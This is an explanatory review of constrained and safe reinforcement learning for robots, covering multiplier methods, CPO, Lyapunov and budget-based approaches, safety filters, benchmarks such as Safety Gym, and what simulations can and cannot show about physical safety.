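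The critics can agree and still be wrong, though, because they all learn from the same data. On a task where a point robot presses buttons, even the raised estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of costs, which makes them hard to learn. The safety margin was therefore least dependable where failures were rare.

On-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's experience, also underestimate costs. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared cost critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low for both a PID-controlled multiplier and constrained policy optimisation, a method that limits each policy update directly.

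Gao and colleagues correct this by storing recent unsafe states and adding a cost near them, based on a state's similarity to its nearest stored neighbours. They deliberately overestimate cost in dangerous areas, which discourages exploration there, and try to avoid changing it in safe areas.

The method raises the extra cost when predictions are too low and reduces it when they are too high. The true cost is unknown, so the method uses the measured cost of recent episodes instead. This brings back some of the sampling noise that the critic was supposed to remove. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations with similar returns.

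Underestimated cost was still a problem in 2026, when *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* identified it as the cause of most off-policy multiplier methods' poor safety. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses an ensemble much like Wu and colleagues' to learn from a fixed dataset, even though this rules out some safe policies.

When a constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a cap, an upper bound on that probability can replace the critic's margin. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses Cantelli's inequality, which gives such a bound from only the mean μ and variance V of the cost. If the cap x is greater than μ, the probability of reaching it is at most V/(V + (x − μ)²). With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and a cap of 25, the bound is 10%. For a normal distribution the true probability would be about 0.13%,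 so a robot that relies on the bound could be far more cautious than necessary.

### Errors near the limit

Choosing the policy with the highest return can lead to violations even when the noise is unbiased. In the 2025 MIT doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng attributes the violations of existing methods to trying to maximize performance at every update. The best policy usually lies close to the limit, where a small estimation error can hide a violation.

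Suppose the program tests each candidate policy on 100 crossings and accepts it if at most five end in a collision. A policy with a true collision probability of 0.07 passes 29% of the time. If it has a higher reward than the safer candidates, the program will choose it whenever it passes.

Allowing at most three collisions reduces that to 7%. But a policy with a true collision probability of 0.04, which meets the limit of 0.05, now fails the test 57% of the time instead of 21%. A fixed safety margin therefore lowers return even when the robot is unlikely to exceed its limit.

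At each training update, Feng's algorithm prioritizes the constraint when a violation is likely and performance otherwise. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also find that training tends to be unstable near the limit, so they add a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit.

*Distributional constrained reinforcement learning for supply chain optimization* (2023) gives an explicit rule for adjusting caution, but for managing stock rather than robots. When the program estimates with high confidence that the current policy meets its limit, it multiplies both the estimated cost and the limit by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.8, a cost of 0.03 and a limit of 0.05 become 0.024 and 0.04. The policy still meets the limit, but the next update may add only 0.016 to the cost instead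 of 0.02, which discourages large steps towards the limit.

Feng reports up to 99% fewer constraint violations than state-of-the-art baselines, with comparable task performance. The thesis's abstract gives this figure without naming the task, environment or baseline. The 99% is a best case, so the typical reduction could be much smaller.

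## What can enforce a limit besides a multiplier?

A multiplier increases the penalty for risk only after the robot has exceeded its limit, and a noisy or biased risk estimate delays the correction further. Other methods try to prevent the violation by checking a policy before adopting it or an action before sending it to the motors.

### Restricting each policy update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, predict the cost of a new policy before switching to it. At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) looks for the policy with the highest predicted return that meets two conditions:

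J_C(π_k) + predicted change in cost ≤ d

average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ_KL

Here π_k is the current policy, and the KL divergence measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those of π_k. The second condition defines a "trust region" in which predictions made from π_k's episodes are still fairly accurate.

Suppose the robot in the room takes the short route 40% of the time, so its collision probability is 0.046. With δ_KL = 0.01, the trust region alone would let the weight θ rise by 0.29, which would bring the risk to 0.052. The cost condition, which approximates the risk with a straight line at its current slope, limits the rise to 0.19. The true risk there is 0.0501, slightly over the limit, because the risk follows a curve as θ rises. CPO then shortens the step until its sampled estimates meet the limit.

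CPO still uses a multiplier, but it solves for a new one at every update, whereas a primal-dual method carries λ over from one update to the next. CPO's multiplier therefore can't lag behind the policy. If no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

The theory allows some violation at each update:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ_KL) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

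ε_C is the largest average change in future cost that the new actions bring in any state. With δ_KL = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_C. Even if ε_C is only 0.001, the excess is 1.4, which is useless as a bound on a collision probability. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that does guarantee the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

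In the simulations that tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. The first two also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to its limit for most of training. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually met the limit in the end, but overshot it on the way. With this method, the four-legged robot on the circling task stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around update 350. The cost then jumped because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

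The primal-dual method used the plain multiplier update with a constant step size, without the damping that Stooke and colleagues added three years later. Every task had only one constraint.

### An allowance for every state

CPO limits the average cost over all the states that the robot visits. Lyapunov methods, named after a tool for proving that physical systems are stable, give each state s its own allowance L(s). The allowances must satisfy:

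c(s) + γ E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) in every state, and L(s₀) ≤ d

The cost now plus the expected allowance in the next state s′ cannot exceed the current allowance. When we add these inequalities along an episode, the intermediate allowances cancel, so the expected total cost is at most L(s₀), the allowance at the start.

In the room, without discounting, suppose the allowance is 0.05 at the fork, 0.10 at the entrance to the short route and 0.01 at the entrance to the long one. The average allowance after the fork can then be at most 0.05, so the robot can take the short route on at most 4/9 of its crossings, as in the exact solution.

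In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020) start from the previous policy's predicted cost and spread the unused part of the limit over the steps of the episode. If the limit is 0.05, the predicted cost is 0.03 and γ is 0.99, the new action in each state may add up to (1 − 0.99) × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the predicted cost. Discounted over an endless episode, these additions total at most 0.02, the unused amount.

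A robot has infinitely many states, so a program can't check the condition in all of them. One version of the method adjusts the network's weights so that the condition holds on average over sampled states. With equal shares, this is CPO's cost condition, so this version loses the separate limit for each state. The other version keeps the separate limits by adding a final layer to the network, which moves each proposed action the shortest distance needed to satisfy the condition. The layer relies on a learned cost critic, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the critic prevent a provable guarantee.

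They tested both versions on simulated tasks that included a running robot with a speed limit and robots that gathered objects while avoiding bombs. Costs quickly settled below the limit, but hovered around it with an ordinary multiplier, even after a grid search for the best starting λ. The version that corrects actions often learned faster and had fewer violations than the one that adjusts weights.

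Chow and colleagues also simulated a wheeled robot that had to reach goals in a building using noisy laser measurements and no map. The limit applied to the total impact energy of collisions, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. The Lyapunov versions reached the goal more often than the multiplier method, whose robot tended to zigzag. But every method finished training above the limit of 100. They suggest that approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit could explain this.

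They then ran one of the trained policies on a Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kg and can travel at 7 km/h. It drove about 500 metres through an office, making 12 short trips five times each, and avoided furniture and people. It wobbled more than in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. The paper gives no collision count and no comparison with another method. Even 60 trips without a collision would show only that the probability of a collision per trip is below about 5%.

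### Giving the policy its remaining budget

A limit on average cost allows some episodes to be far over it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep every episode within the limit. They add the unspent budget z to the state that the policy receives, and update it after every step:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ_c, with z₀ = d

Here c_t is the cost of step t and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. If z falls below zero, the program replaces the reward with a large penalty. Suppose the budget is 2 and the first three steps cost 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4.

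| After step | Cost of the step | Budget left, γ_c = 1 | Budget left, γ_c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

Without discounting, the robot exceeds its budget on the third step and receives the penalty. With γ_c = 0.9, later costs count for less, so the robot is still within budget. Sootla and colleagues used γ_c = 1 in their experiments.

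Because the policy receives its remaining budget as an input, it can take risks early in an episode and act more cautiously when little remains. When the experimenters removed this input on a double-pendulum task, the policy became too cautious and left part of the budget unused. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 worked at budgets of 40 and 80, so an engineer could change the limit without retraining.

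In theory, an infinite penalty makes the best policy stay within budget with probability 1, provided some policy can do so. In the room, no policy can, because both routes sometimes end in a collision. Training also requires a finite penalty, which in the room would act like the fixed collision penalty. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, apparently for numerical reasons.

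Sootla and colleagues tested five training runs per method on 100 episodes each. In a pendulum task with a budget of 30, their new method kept every episode within budget with each of three learning algorithms, while multiplier methods and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. By the 3/n rule, 500 episodes without a violation show at best that the failure rate is below 0.6%. On Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget even with the new method, and a few others had much lower returns because the robot prioritized safety.

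The method does not address violations during training. Sootla and colleagues did not test it with several constraints, each of which would add a number to the state, and this can slow learning. They also concede that a multiplier may need less data.

### Correcting the action before it reaches the motors

A safety filter checks every action while the robot is running. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter allows an action only if h would shrink no faster than a constant times its current value. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. If the robot can set its speed directly and the constant is 2 per second, it may drive at up to 1 m/s when the wall is 0.5 metres away and 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 metres away.

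A heavy robot can't change its speed instantly, so the filter has to limit its acceleration instead. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use a rule of this form:

acceleration ≤ (k²/4)x − kv

Here v is the speed towards the wall and k sets how late the robot may brake. With k = 4, the limit is 4x − 4v. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². At a gap of 3 metres the limit is 4 m/s², so the filter leaves the acceleration unchanged. At 2 metres the limit is zero, so the filter reduces the acceleration to zero. After that, the limit is negative and the robot has to brake, but never at more than about 1.5 m/s².

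When a robot has several joints and several limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose. Engineers call this step a projection.

ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold) builds the limit into the actions instead of correcting them afterward. For a limit such as a wall, it adds the robot's distance from the wall as an extra variable and lets the policy choose only movements that keep position and distance consistent. It also scales movements so that the same command moves the robot more slowly when the wall is close. The policy can then explore freely, because every command it can issue is permitted. ATACOM still requires a model of how commands move the robot.

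Another option is to replace the unsafe action entirely by having a trusted controller take over. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes this approach, often called Simplex, from projection. The trusted controller can be a learned recovery policy, trained only to stay safe.

Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) combine the two ideas in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They train a backup policy to avoid unsafe states and use its predicted future cost to judge how dangerous each state is. The filter picks whichever action keeps this predicted cost low enough while staying closest to the ordinary policy's choice. The engineer doesn't need exact equations of motion, but does need a probability distribution over the possible ones. The guarantee applies to each step, so it is weaker for a whole episode.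 All the tests were in simulation.

### When the filter has no good action to offer

Suppose a person steps out 0.5 metres in front of a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s. The braking rule with k = 4 requires a deceleration of 4 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s². The quadratic program then has no solution, even though full braking would stop the robot in 0.375 metres. The robot's next action depends on the fallback the engineer programmed.

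*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) added various filters to trained driving policies and found that collisions happened mainly because a filter's optimisation problem had no solution. Only filters that always kept a backup manoeuvre available prevented every collision, on both familiar and unfamiliar road maps. With the other filters, every collision followed a step at which the problem had no solution, and the filters had to relax their conditions in 18–59% of steps. Avoiding collisions also increased traffic flow from 0.87 vehicles per second to about 1.2.

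A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from doing its job. If the robot drives straight at a round pillar with its goal on the far side, the filter removes the forward motion and may leave no sideways motion, in which case the robot stops. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) list these unwanted resting points among the side effects of filters in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, along with endless loops and unbounded paths. They remove some of the resting points by tuning the controller and the filter together, but only for linear systems.

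Small errors in the model weaken the guarantee only slightly. For a limit on joint speed, Muraccioli and colleagues show that the speed eventually exceeds the limit by at most the error in predicted acceleration divided by k. An error of 2 rad/s² with k = 10 could put a joint 0.2 rad/s over its limit. A larger k reduces the excess but lets the robot brake later and harder.

### The case for and against multipliers

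| Method | Model of the robot | Limit during training | What the limit covers | If the model or critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Not needed | No guarantee | Usually the average episode | Updates from measured costs can correct some errors, but slowly |
| CPO | Not needed | Approximately, at each update | The average episode | An update can exceed the limit; later updates reduce the cost |
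| Lyapunov | Not needed | Approximately, at each update | The average episode, through conditions on states | The method can approve unsafe actions |
| Sauté RL | Not needed | No guarantee | Every episode, in theory | The budget count stays right, but the policy may still overspend |
| Filter | Usually needed | Yes, if the filter is active and has a solution | Every step, or each step with high probability | The robot may exceed its limit, or the filter may have no solution |

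The strongest argument for multipliers is that an engineer can add one to almost any learning algorithm and only has to measure the cost, not predict the robot's motion. This helps with a cost such as total impact energy in a crowded office, where nobody can write down how people will move. Handling several constraints only requires several multipliers, which balanced five types of constraint in Ishihara and colleagues' standing-up task. Filters can handle many constraints too, but each added constraint makes it more likely that no action satisfies them all.

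The main argument against multipliers is that they enforce the limit softly. A high λ heavily penalizes collisions during training but doesn't block the actions that cause them, and λ usually has no effect after training ends. Relying on a penalty alone is a serious drawback for a torque rating or a joint limit, where the safe range is known exactly. CPO and Lyapunov methods tighten control during training, but they don't fully solve this problem because they also depend on learned or sampled predictions.

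### Training for safety and filtering as well

An engineer can use both approaches, but a policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated point robot to reach goals among obstacles. Some versions trained with a barrier-function filter, some with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, and some with both. The table shows how often each version reached its goal in 1,000 test environments.

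| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed at test time, the policy trained only with the filter did worse than the ordinary one. It had never experienced the collisions that its actions would have caused. Most of the safety that remained without the filter came from the penalty. Adding the filter to penalty training raised success by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The filter helped more when training included random disturbances, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%.

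The filter can also be learned. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy trained through a fixed, learned filter scored 99.98% on safety in one environment and 100% in another. A policy trained without accounting for the filter's corrections had a lower return because it did not adapt to them.

*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) reports that, with 20 obstacles, an ordinary policy collided in 19.4% of runs and one trained with a barrier-function penalty collided in 15.6%. Adding a filter reduced these rates to 10.8% and 9.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the filter, but it was far from guaranteeing safety. The paper attributes the remaining collisions to conflicting constraints, limits on the robot's acceleration, and the mismatch between theory that assumes continuous control and a controller that acts at intervals.

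Muraccioli and colleagues tested the combination on a physical Unitree H1 humanoid. They trained its walking policy with a method that randomly ends episodes when the robot breaks a constraint, rather than with a multiplier. The table shows violations per second without a filter, with a filter that stays close to the policy's torques, and with one that stays close to the resulting accelerations.

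| Limit | Policy alone | Torque-based filter | Acceleration-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the better filter, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque violations, which a simple torque cap might also have prevented. Joint-speed violations fell only slightly with one filter and rose with the other. The policy had been trained without a speed limit, and the filter's model of the robot was inaccurate. The manufacturer's description of the robot's mass was off by more than 8 kg, and the team could only partly correct it. In simulation, where the model was accurate, both filters eliminated all violations.

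In a harder simulated test, the humanoid had to walk fast. With or without the torque cap, it exceeded a joint limit or hit itself after a median of about 2.6 seconds. The filters prevented both failures and raised the median time to failure to about 3 seconds. Every filtered run ended in a fall, which none of the constraints ruled out.

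## What do grid worlds and waypoint simulations prove?

Most of the experiments described so far were simulations, and many of the simulated robots were single points on a plane. Some even simpler tests divide the plane into squares.

### A penalty on a 64-cell grid

*Chance-Constrained Motion Planning*, a course project by Gollamudi and Patil at the University of Texas at Austin, uses a typical grid world. A robot learns to cross a grid of 64 cells with an obstacle between the start and the goal. An episode ends in failure if the robot enters an obstacle cell or an outer boundary cell. Each move goes in the chosen direction 90% of the time and slips diagonally otherwise, 5% to each side. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each move and 5 for reaching the goal, and a fixed penalty η for a failure.

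The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each cell. After 100,000 episodes, the policy trained with η = 15 set off west along the shorter, riskier route, while the policy trained with η = 50 set off east along the longer, safer one. The plotted results are averages over ten runs.

The project found the failure probability of a finished policy by keeping the policy fixed and scoring a failure as 1 and everything else as 0, as Geibel and Wysotzki had done. The heavier penalty gave the lower probability, but the two values appear only on a graph.

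The project shows that a larger penalty leads to the safer route, but not which penalty suits a given threshold. Gollamudi and Patil write that the exact correspondence can be worked out but is outside the project's scope. If both policies are optimal for their penalties, we can infer that the safer route reduces return by between 15 and 50 units for each unit of failure probability it avoids.

### The standard benchmarks

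Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' set of simulated tasks, has three robots. Point moves on a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two driven wheels that it must coordinate. Doggo has four legs, with three controls per leg. The robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box to a target.

The simulator can include five kinds of hazard: circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Robots usually detect them through "pseudo-lidar". Real lidar measures the distance to whatever surface a laser beam hits, whereas the simulated version reads the objects' positions directly and reports each kind of object separately.

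By default, an unsafe step counts as 1 and any other step as 0. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so a robot may spend 2.5% of every run in a forbidden circle. Many later papers kept the limit of 25.

They tested several algorithms on 18 tasks. The table gives each algorithm's return as a share of ordinary PPO's, and its cost above the limit as a share of PPO's excess. TRPO is an older algorithm that restricts each policy update to a trust region, and CPO builds on it.

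| Method | Return, all tasks | Excess cost, all tasks | Return, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The multiplier methods nearly met the limit but lost most of the return, and almost all of it on Doggo. CPO kept much more return but exceeded the limit on nearly every task. Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO controlled cost better. Ray and colleagues attribute their different result to approximation errors on harder tasks, but they also left out a learned failure predictor that the original experiments used.

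Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark in *Safety-Gymnasium* and added a racing car, an ant-like robot, speed limits for running robots, camera-based tasks, teams of robots, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. They also published 16 algorithms and kept the limit of 25. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO with a multiplier had 98% lower cost and 45% lower reward than ordinary PPO.

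### Guiding agents through waypoints

A simulated robot often fails to learn a long journey that it could manage in short stages. Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) therefore combined constrained learning with route planning in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The paper is also the second part of the doctoral thesis discussed earlier.

Their method has four steps:

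1. Train an unconstrained policy that can head for any given goal, along with critics that predict the distance and the cost of getting there.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the policy with a Lagrange multiplier, so that it takes safer paths.
3. Build a map from stored observations, linking pairs of places and removing links whose predicted distance or cost is too high.
4. Plan a chain of waypoints for each agent, so that no two agents occupy the same place at once, and let the safer policy drive from one waypoint to the next.

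Feng and colleagues give each step a cost that falls steadily from 2 at the edge of an obstacle to 0 at a set distance from it. "Risk" in their results therefore means accumulated closeness to obstacles rather than a collision probability. They treat the cost limit as a setting that makes the agent more or less cautious, and don't require strict compliance.

The experiments used 50 problems at each level of difficulty. The table shows the average cost for some of them, including the hardest problems on one of four indoor maps. The figures for ten agents cover only the two methods that use planning, because learned policies without planning failed to bring several agents to their goals.

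| Problem | Agents | Ordinary policy | Ordinary planning | Constrained policy | Constrained policy and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, easy | 1 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Plane, easy | 10 | – | 8.69 | – | 2.24 |
| Plane, hard | 1 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 4.19 | 3.09 |
| Indoor images, hard | 1 | 13.41 | 12.35 | 10.43 | 9.62 |
| Indoor images, hard | 10 | – | 27.37 | – | 13.87 |

Feng reports risk reductions of up to 74.2% in the planar tasks and 49.3% in the image-based ones. These figures match the two rows for ten agents, so the baseline is a planner that ignores safety. For a single agent on the easy problems, that planner tripled the ordinary policy's cost, and the new method only brought it back down.

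Improving on the constrained policy alone is a harder test for planning. On the hardest image-based problems with one agent, adding planning lowered the cost by 6% to 25%, depending on the map, which is useful but much less than the headline figures. The methods in the 49.3% comparison also had different success rates, with the ordinary planner bringing agents to their goals in 62% of cases and the new method in 92%.

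*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) limits the total risk across all agents, which is closer to the constrained problem in the rest of this report.

### What a simple simulation can establish

A grid world is small enough to solve exactly. With 64 cells and four actions, a linear program with at most 256 unknowns gives the best policy under any limit on failure probability. The unknowns are how many times the robot is expected to take each action in each cell. If a learning algorithm settles on a different policy, then either the code is wrong or the method doesn't find the optimum. Paternain and colleagues used a grid this way when they compared exact policies with policy-gradient steps.

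Simple tests also make it easier to locate a failure. Gollamudi and Patil repeated their experiment on a continuous square and first estimated the return with a polynomial, but the estimates diverged. They suspected that the smooth polynomial forced similar values on neighbouring points even when one was unsafe and the other was close to the goal. The estimates converged when they divided the square into small tiles, each with its own value. On a physical robot, the same fault could have looked like a bad sensor or a loose wheel.

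The Doggo results also isolate a problem more precisely than a single low score would. The robot learned to walk and reach goals when trained without constraints, and the multiplier methods handled several of the Point robot's tasks. The difficulty therefore lies in learning to walk and stay safe at the same time.

Simulation also makes it practical to repeat training many times. Spoor and colleagues used about 57,000 processor-core hours for their 2,480 training runs, or 148 days on a 16-core computer. At 20 decisions per second, a physical robot would take 20 days to complete one of those runs and almost 140 years to complete them all.

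All of this is evidence about algorithms. It doesn't show that the finished policy would be safe outside the simulator, because the policy has learned to be safe only in the simulated world.

### The distance a robot needs to stop

In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, each action is a displacement that the program adds to the agent's position. An agent heading for a wall can stop dead on the next step. A physical robot keeps moving while its computer processes the sensor readings and while its brakes work. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, it needs a distance of:

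v × t + v²/(2a)

At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², this is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.16 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.00 m | 1.40 m |

A point robot that can stop instantly never learns to leave room for braking. If its safety constraint covers only contact with obstacles, the fastest safe policy drives at full speed right up to them. The robot also never learns to slow down where it can't see far ahead. A physical robot that comes round a cabinet and can see only 0.2 metres ahead would have to stay below 0.58 m/s to stop in time.

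Some simple simulations avoid this fault. In Safety Gym, one of the Point robot's controls applies a force, so the robot has momentum and must learn to brake.

Delay causes a second problem. At ten decisions per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds means that two commands are always on their way to the motors. The robot's position and speed no longer determine what happens next, so the problem is not a Markov decision process. An engineer can fix this by adding the last two commands to the state, but won't discover the need for this in a simulation without delay.

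### Other things a simple simulation leaves out

Feng and colleagues' agents know their exact coordinates on a plane, but a physical robot has to allow for sensor error. Suppose a robot must stay at least 10 centimetres from furniture and its distance readings have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If it stops when the reading is 10 centimetres, it will be too close about half the time. To be too close only 5% of the time, it has to stop at a reading of about 18 centimetres.

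A robot in Safety Gym can drive through the circles it is meant to avoid, incurring a cost of 1 for each step inside, whereas a real collision can topple the robot or injure somebody. Driving faster can also lower this cost. At ten steps per second, crossing a circle 0.4 metres wide incurs a cost of 4 at 1 m/s but 2 at 2 m/s, although a real impact at the higher speed would have four times the energy.

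Gremlins are simple moving objects, whereas a person may step aside, freeze or reach out to touch the robot. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't fully include the safety constraints that matter when people and machines work together. A person walking towards the robot also increases the gap it needs to stop safely. The robot in the example takes 0.7 seconds to stop from 1 m/s. Somebody approaching at 1.5 m/s covers 1.05 metres in that time, so the robot has to react when the gap is 1.5 metres instead of 0.45.

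A simulator has the location of every hazard in advance and reports the cost at each step without error. A physical robot needs a detector to identify unsafe events. If the detector misses a fifth of all collisions, a multiplier that holds the measured collision probability at 0.05 allows a true probability of 0.0625. Limits on joint angles are easier to monitor, because robots commonly measure those angles. Safety-Gymnasium's robotic hands have constraints of this kind, such as keeping a finger joint within 10 degrees of its centre when it could move 20 degrees either way.

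Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for ten million steps each. A robot that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 throughout would still have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. They point out that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by large neural networks, notes that trials on physical robots are expensive and that unsafe exploration there has physical consequences. An algorithm that needs 250,000 violations may be unusable outside a simulator even if it is correct.

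Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles for every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one layout. But Ray and colleagues drew their training and test layouts from the same distribution, so their results don't show how a robot handles situations outside it. Suppose the long route in the room has a collision probability of 0.01 in simulation, but one real crossing in 100 involves something the simulator lacks, such as a glass door, and the robot hits it half the time. The true probability is then about 0.015. More simulated crossings would make the estimate of 0.01 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.015.

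An engineer can easily measure the effect of some omissions by training a policy without, say, delay and then testing it with delay. Charvet and colleagues did this with disturbances on their simulated pendulum. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built a simulator for such tests, *safe-control-gym*. It can disturb the commands, the sensor readings, and physical properties such as the robot's mass, and repeat exactly the same disturbance for each method.

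### When one algorithm beats another

Many papers use these simulations to show that a new algorithm is better than an old one, which requires a fair implementation of the old one. Ji and colleagues compared different implementations of the same algorithms. On a humanoid with a speed limit, CPO earned 71% of the unconstrained return in their implementation, 36% in a second and 5% in a third, all within the cost limit. A new method that beat only the third implementation could still be much worse than the first.

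An algorithm can also appear safe in one implementation but not in another. On the Point robot's goal task, where the cost limit was 25, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of about 37 in Ji and colleagues' version and 19 in OpenAI's.

A low cost can also be misleading if the return isn't reported with it. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, three of the constrained methods had costs of practically zero when Doggo had to reach goals, but their returns were at most 5% of the unconstrained method's, so they scored about the same as a robot that stood still would have.

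Ray and colleagues used three random seeds, and so did Ji and colleagues when they compared implementations. In Spoor and colleagues' larger study, PID control on the button task had an average cost of 24.85, with a standard deviation of 8.39 across seeds. With that much variation, an average over three seeds has a standard error of 4.8. If the true average were 25, about a third of three-seed experiments would produce an average below 20 or above 30.

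Tuning on the test task makes this worse. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that all have a true average cost of 25, runs each with three seeds and reports the lowest result. With the same variation, that result would be about 16 on average. The team can avoid this error by running the chosen setting again with new seeds. Testing it on other tasks would be better still, because the setting may suit only the task used to choose it. Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warn that their results don't show the best each type of algorithm can do. Spoor and colleagues found that rankings can also change with the cost limit.

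Chen and colleagues' point-robot and lunar-lander experiments compare ways of estimating risk, but they too provide little evidence about how a physical robot would behave.

### Richer simulators

Newer tests use camera images, furnished rooms and spoken or written instructions. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes in images and an instruction, such as "fetch the mug", and outputs movements. SafeVLA (2025) uses a Lagrange multiplier when fine-tuning such a model. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has indoor navigation and fetching tasks, and its safety categories include corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

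This is much closer to a household robot's work than a circle on a plane, but the constraint still limits only the expected total cost of an episode. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training treats safety as a soft objective and provides no explicit way to enforce a boundary once the robot is running. It proposes adding a constraint layer that checks the model's actions during operation, much like the filters described earlier.

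Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, change the training instead. Each state has a safety margin, which is negative when the robot is violating a constraint, and a critic predicts the lowest margin still to come. If the next three margins are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the lowest is −0.1, and the two good steps can't make up for the bad one. Leaving discounting aside, training works as follows:

- Where the predicted margin is comfortably positive, the program trains the policy only on the task reward.
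- Elsewhere, it ignores the reward and trains the policy only to raise the margin.

A multiplier still sets the weight on the second kind of update, but it has no effect in states that the critic considers safe.

The method also addresses hazards that nobody has marked in advance. A separate vision-language model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The program then adjusts the scores to fit a single label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Labelling whole episodes saves a great deal of work but is imprecise, because an image from long before a collision gets the same label as one from the moment of impact.

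Tayal and Nambi tested five navigation and manipulation environments, including two from Safety-CHORES. On average, the total cost was 57% lower than with SafeVLA and the success rate was 0.13 higher. These are large improvements over a recent method, but total cost doesn't show how many episodes were free of violations. Tayal and Nambi report safety as a measured result, not a guarantee, because the critic inherits errors from limited data and from the image scores.

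A simulator can have realistic images without realistic motion. One of the five environments uses a Dubins car, a textbook model that normally drives forward at constant speed and can only steer, so it involves no braking. Feng and colleagues' indoor maps are detailed digital copies of furnished rooms, but agents can stop as abruptly there as on the empty plane, so a policy could learn to recognise a sofa without learning how early to brake for it.

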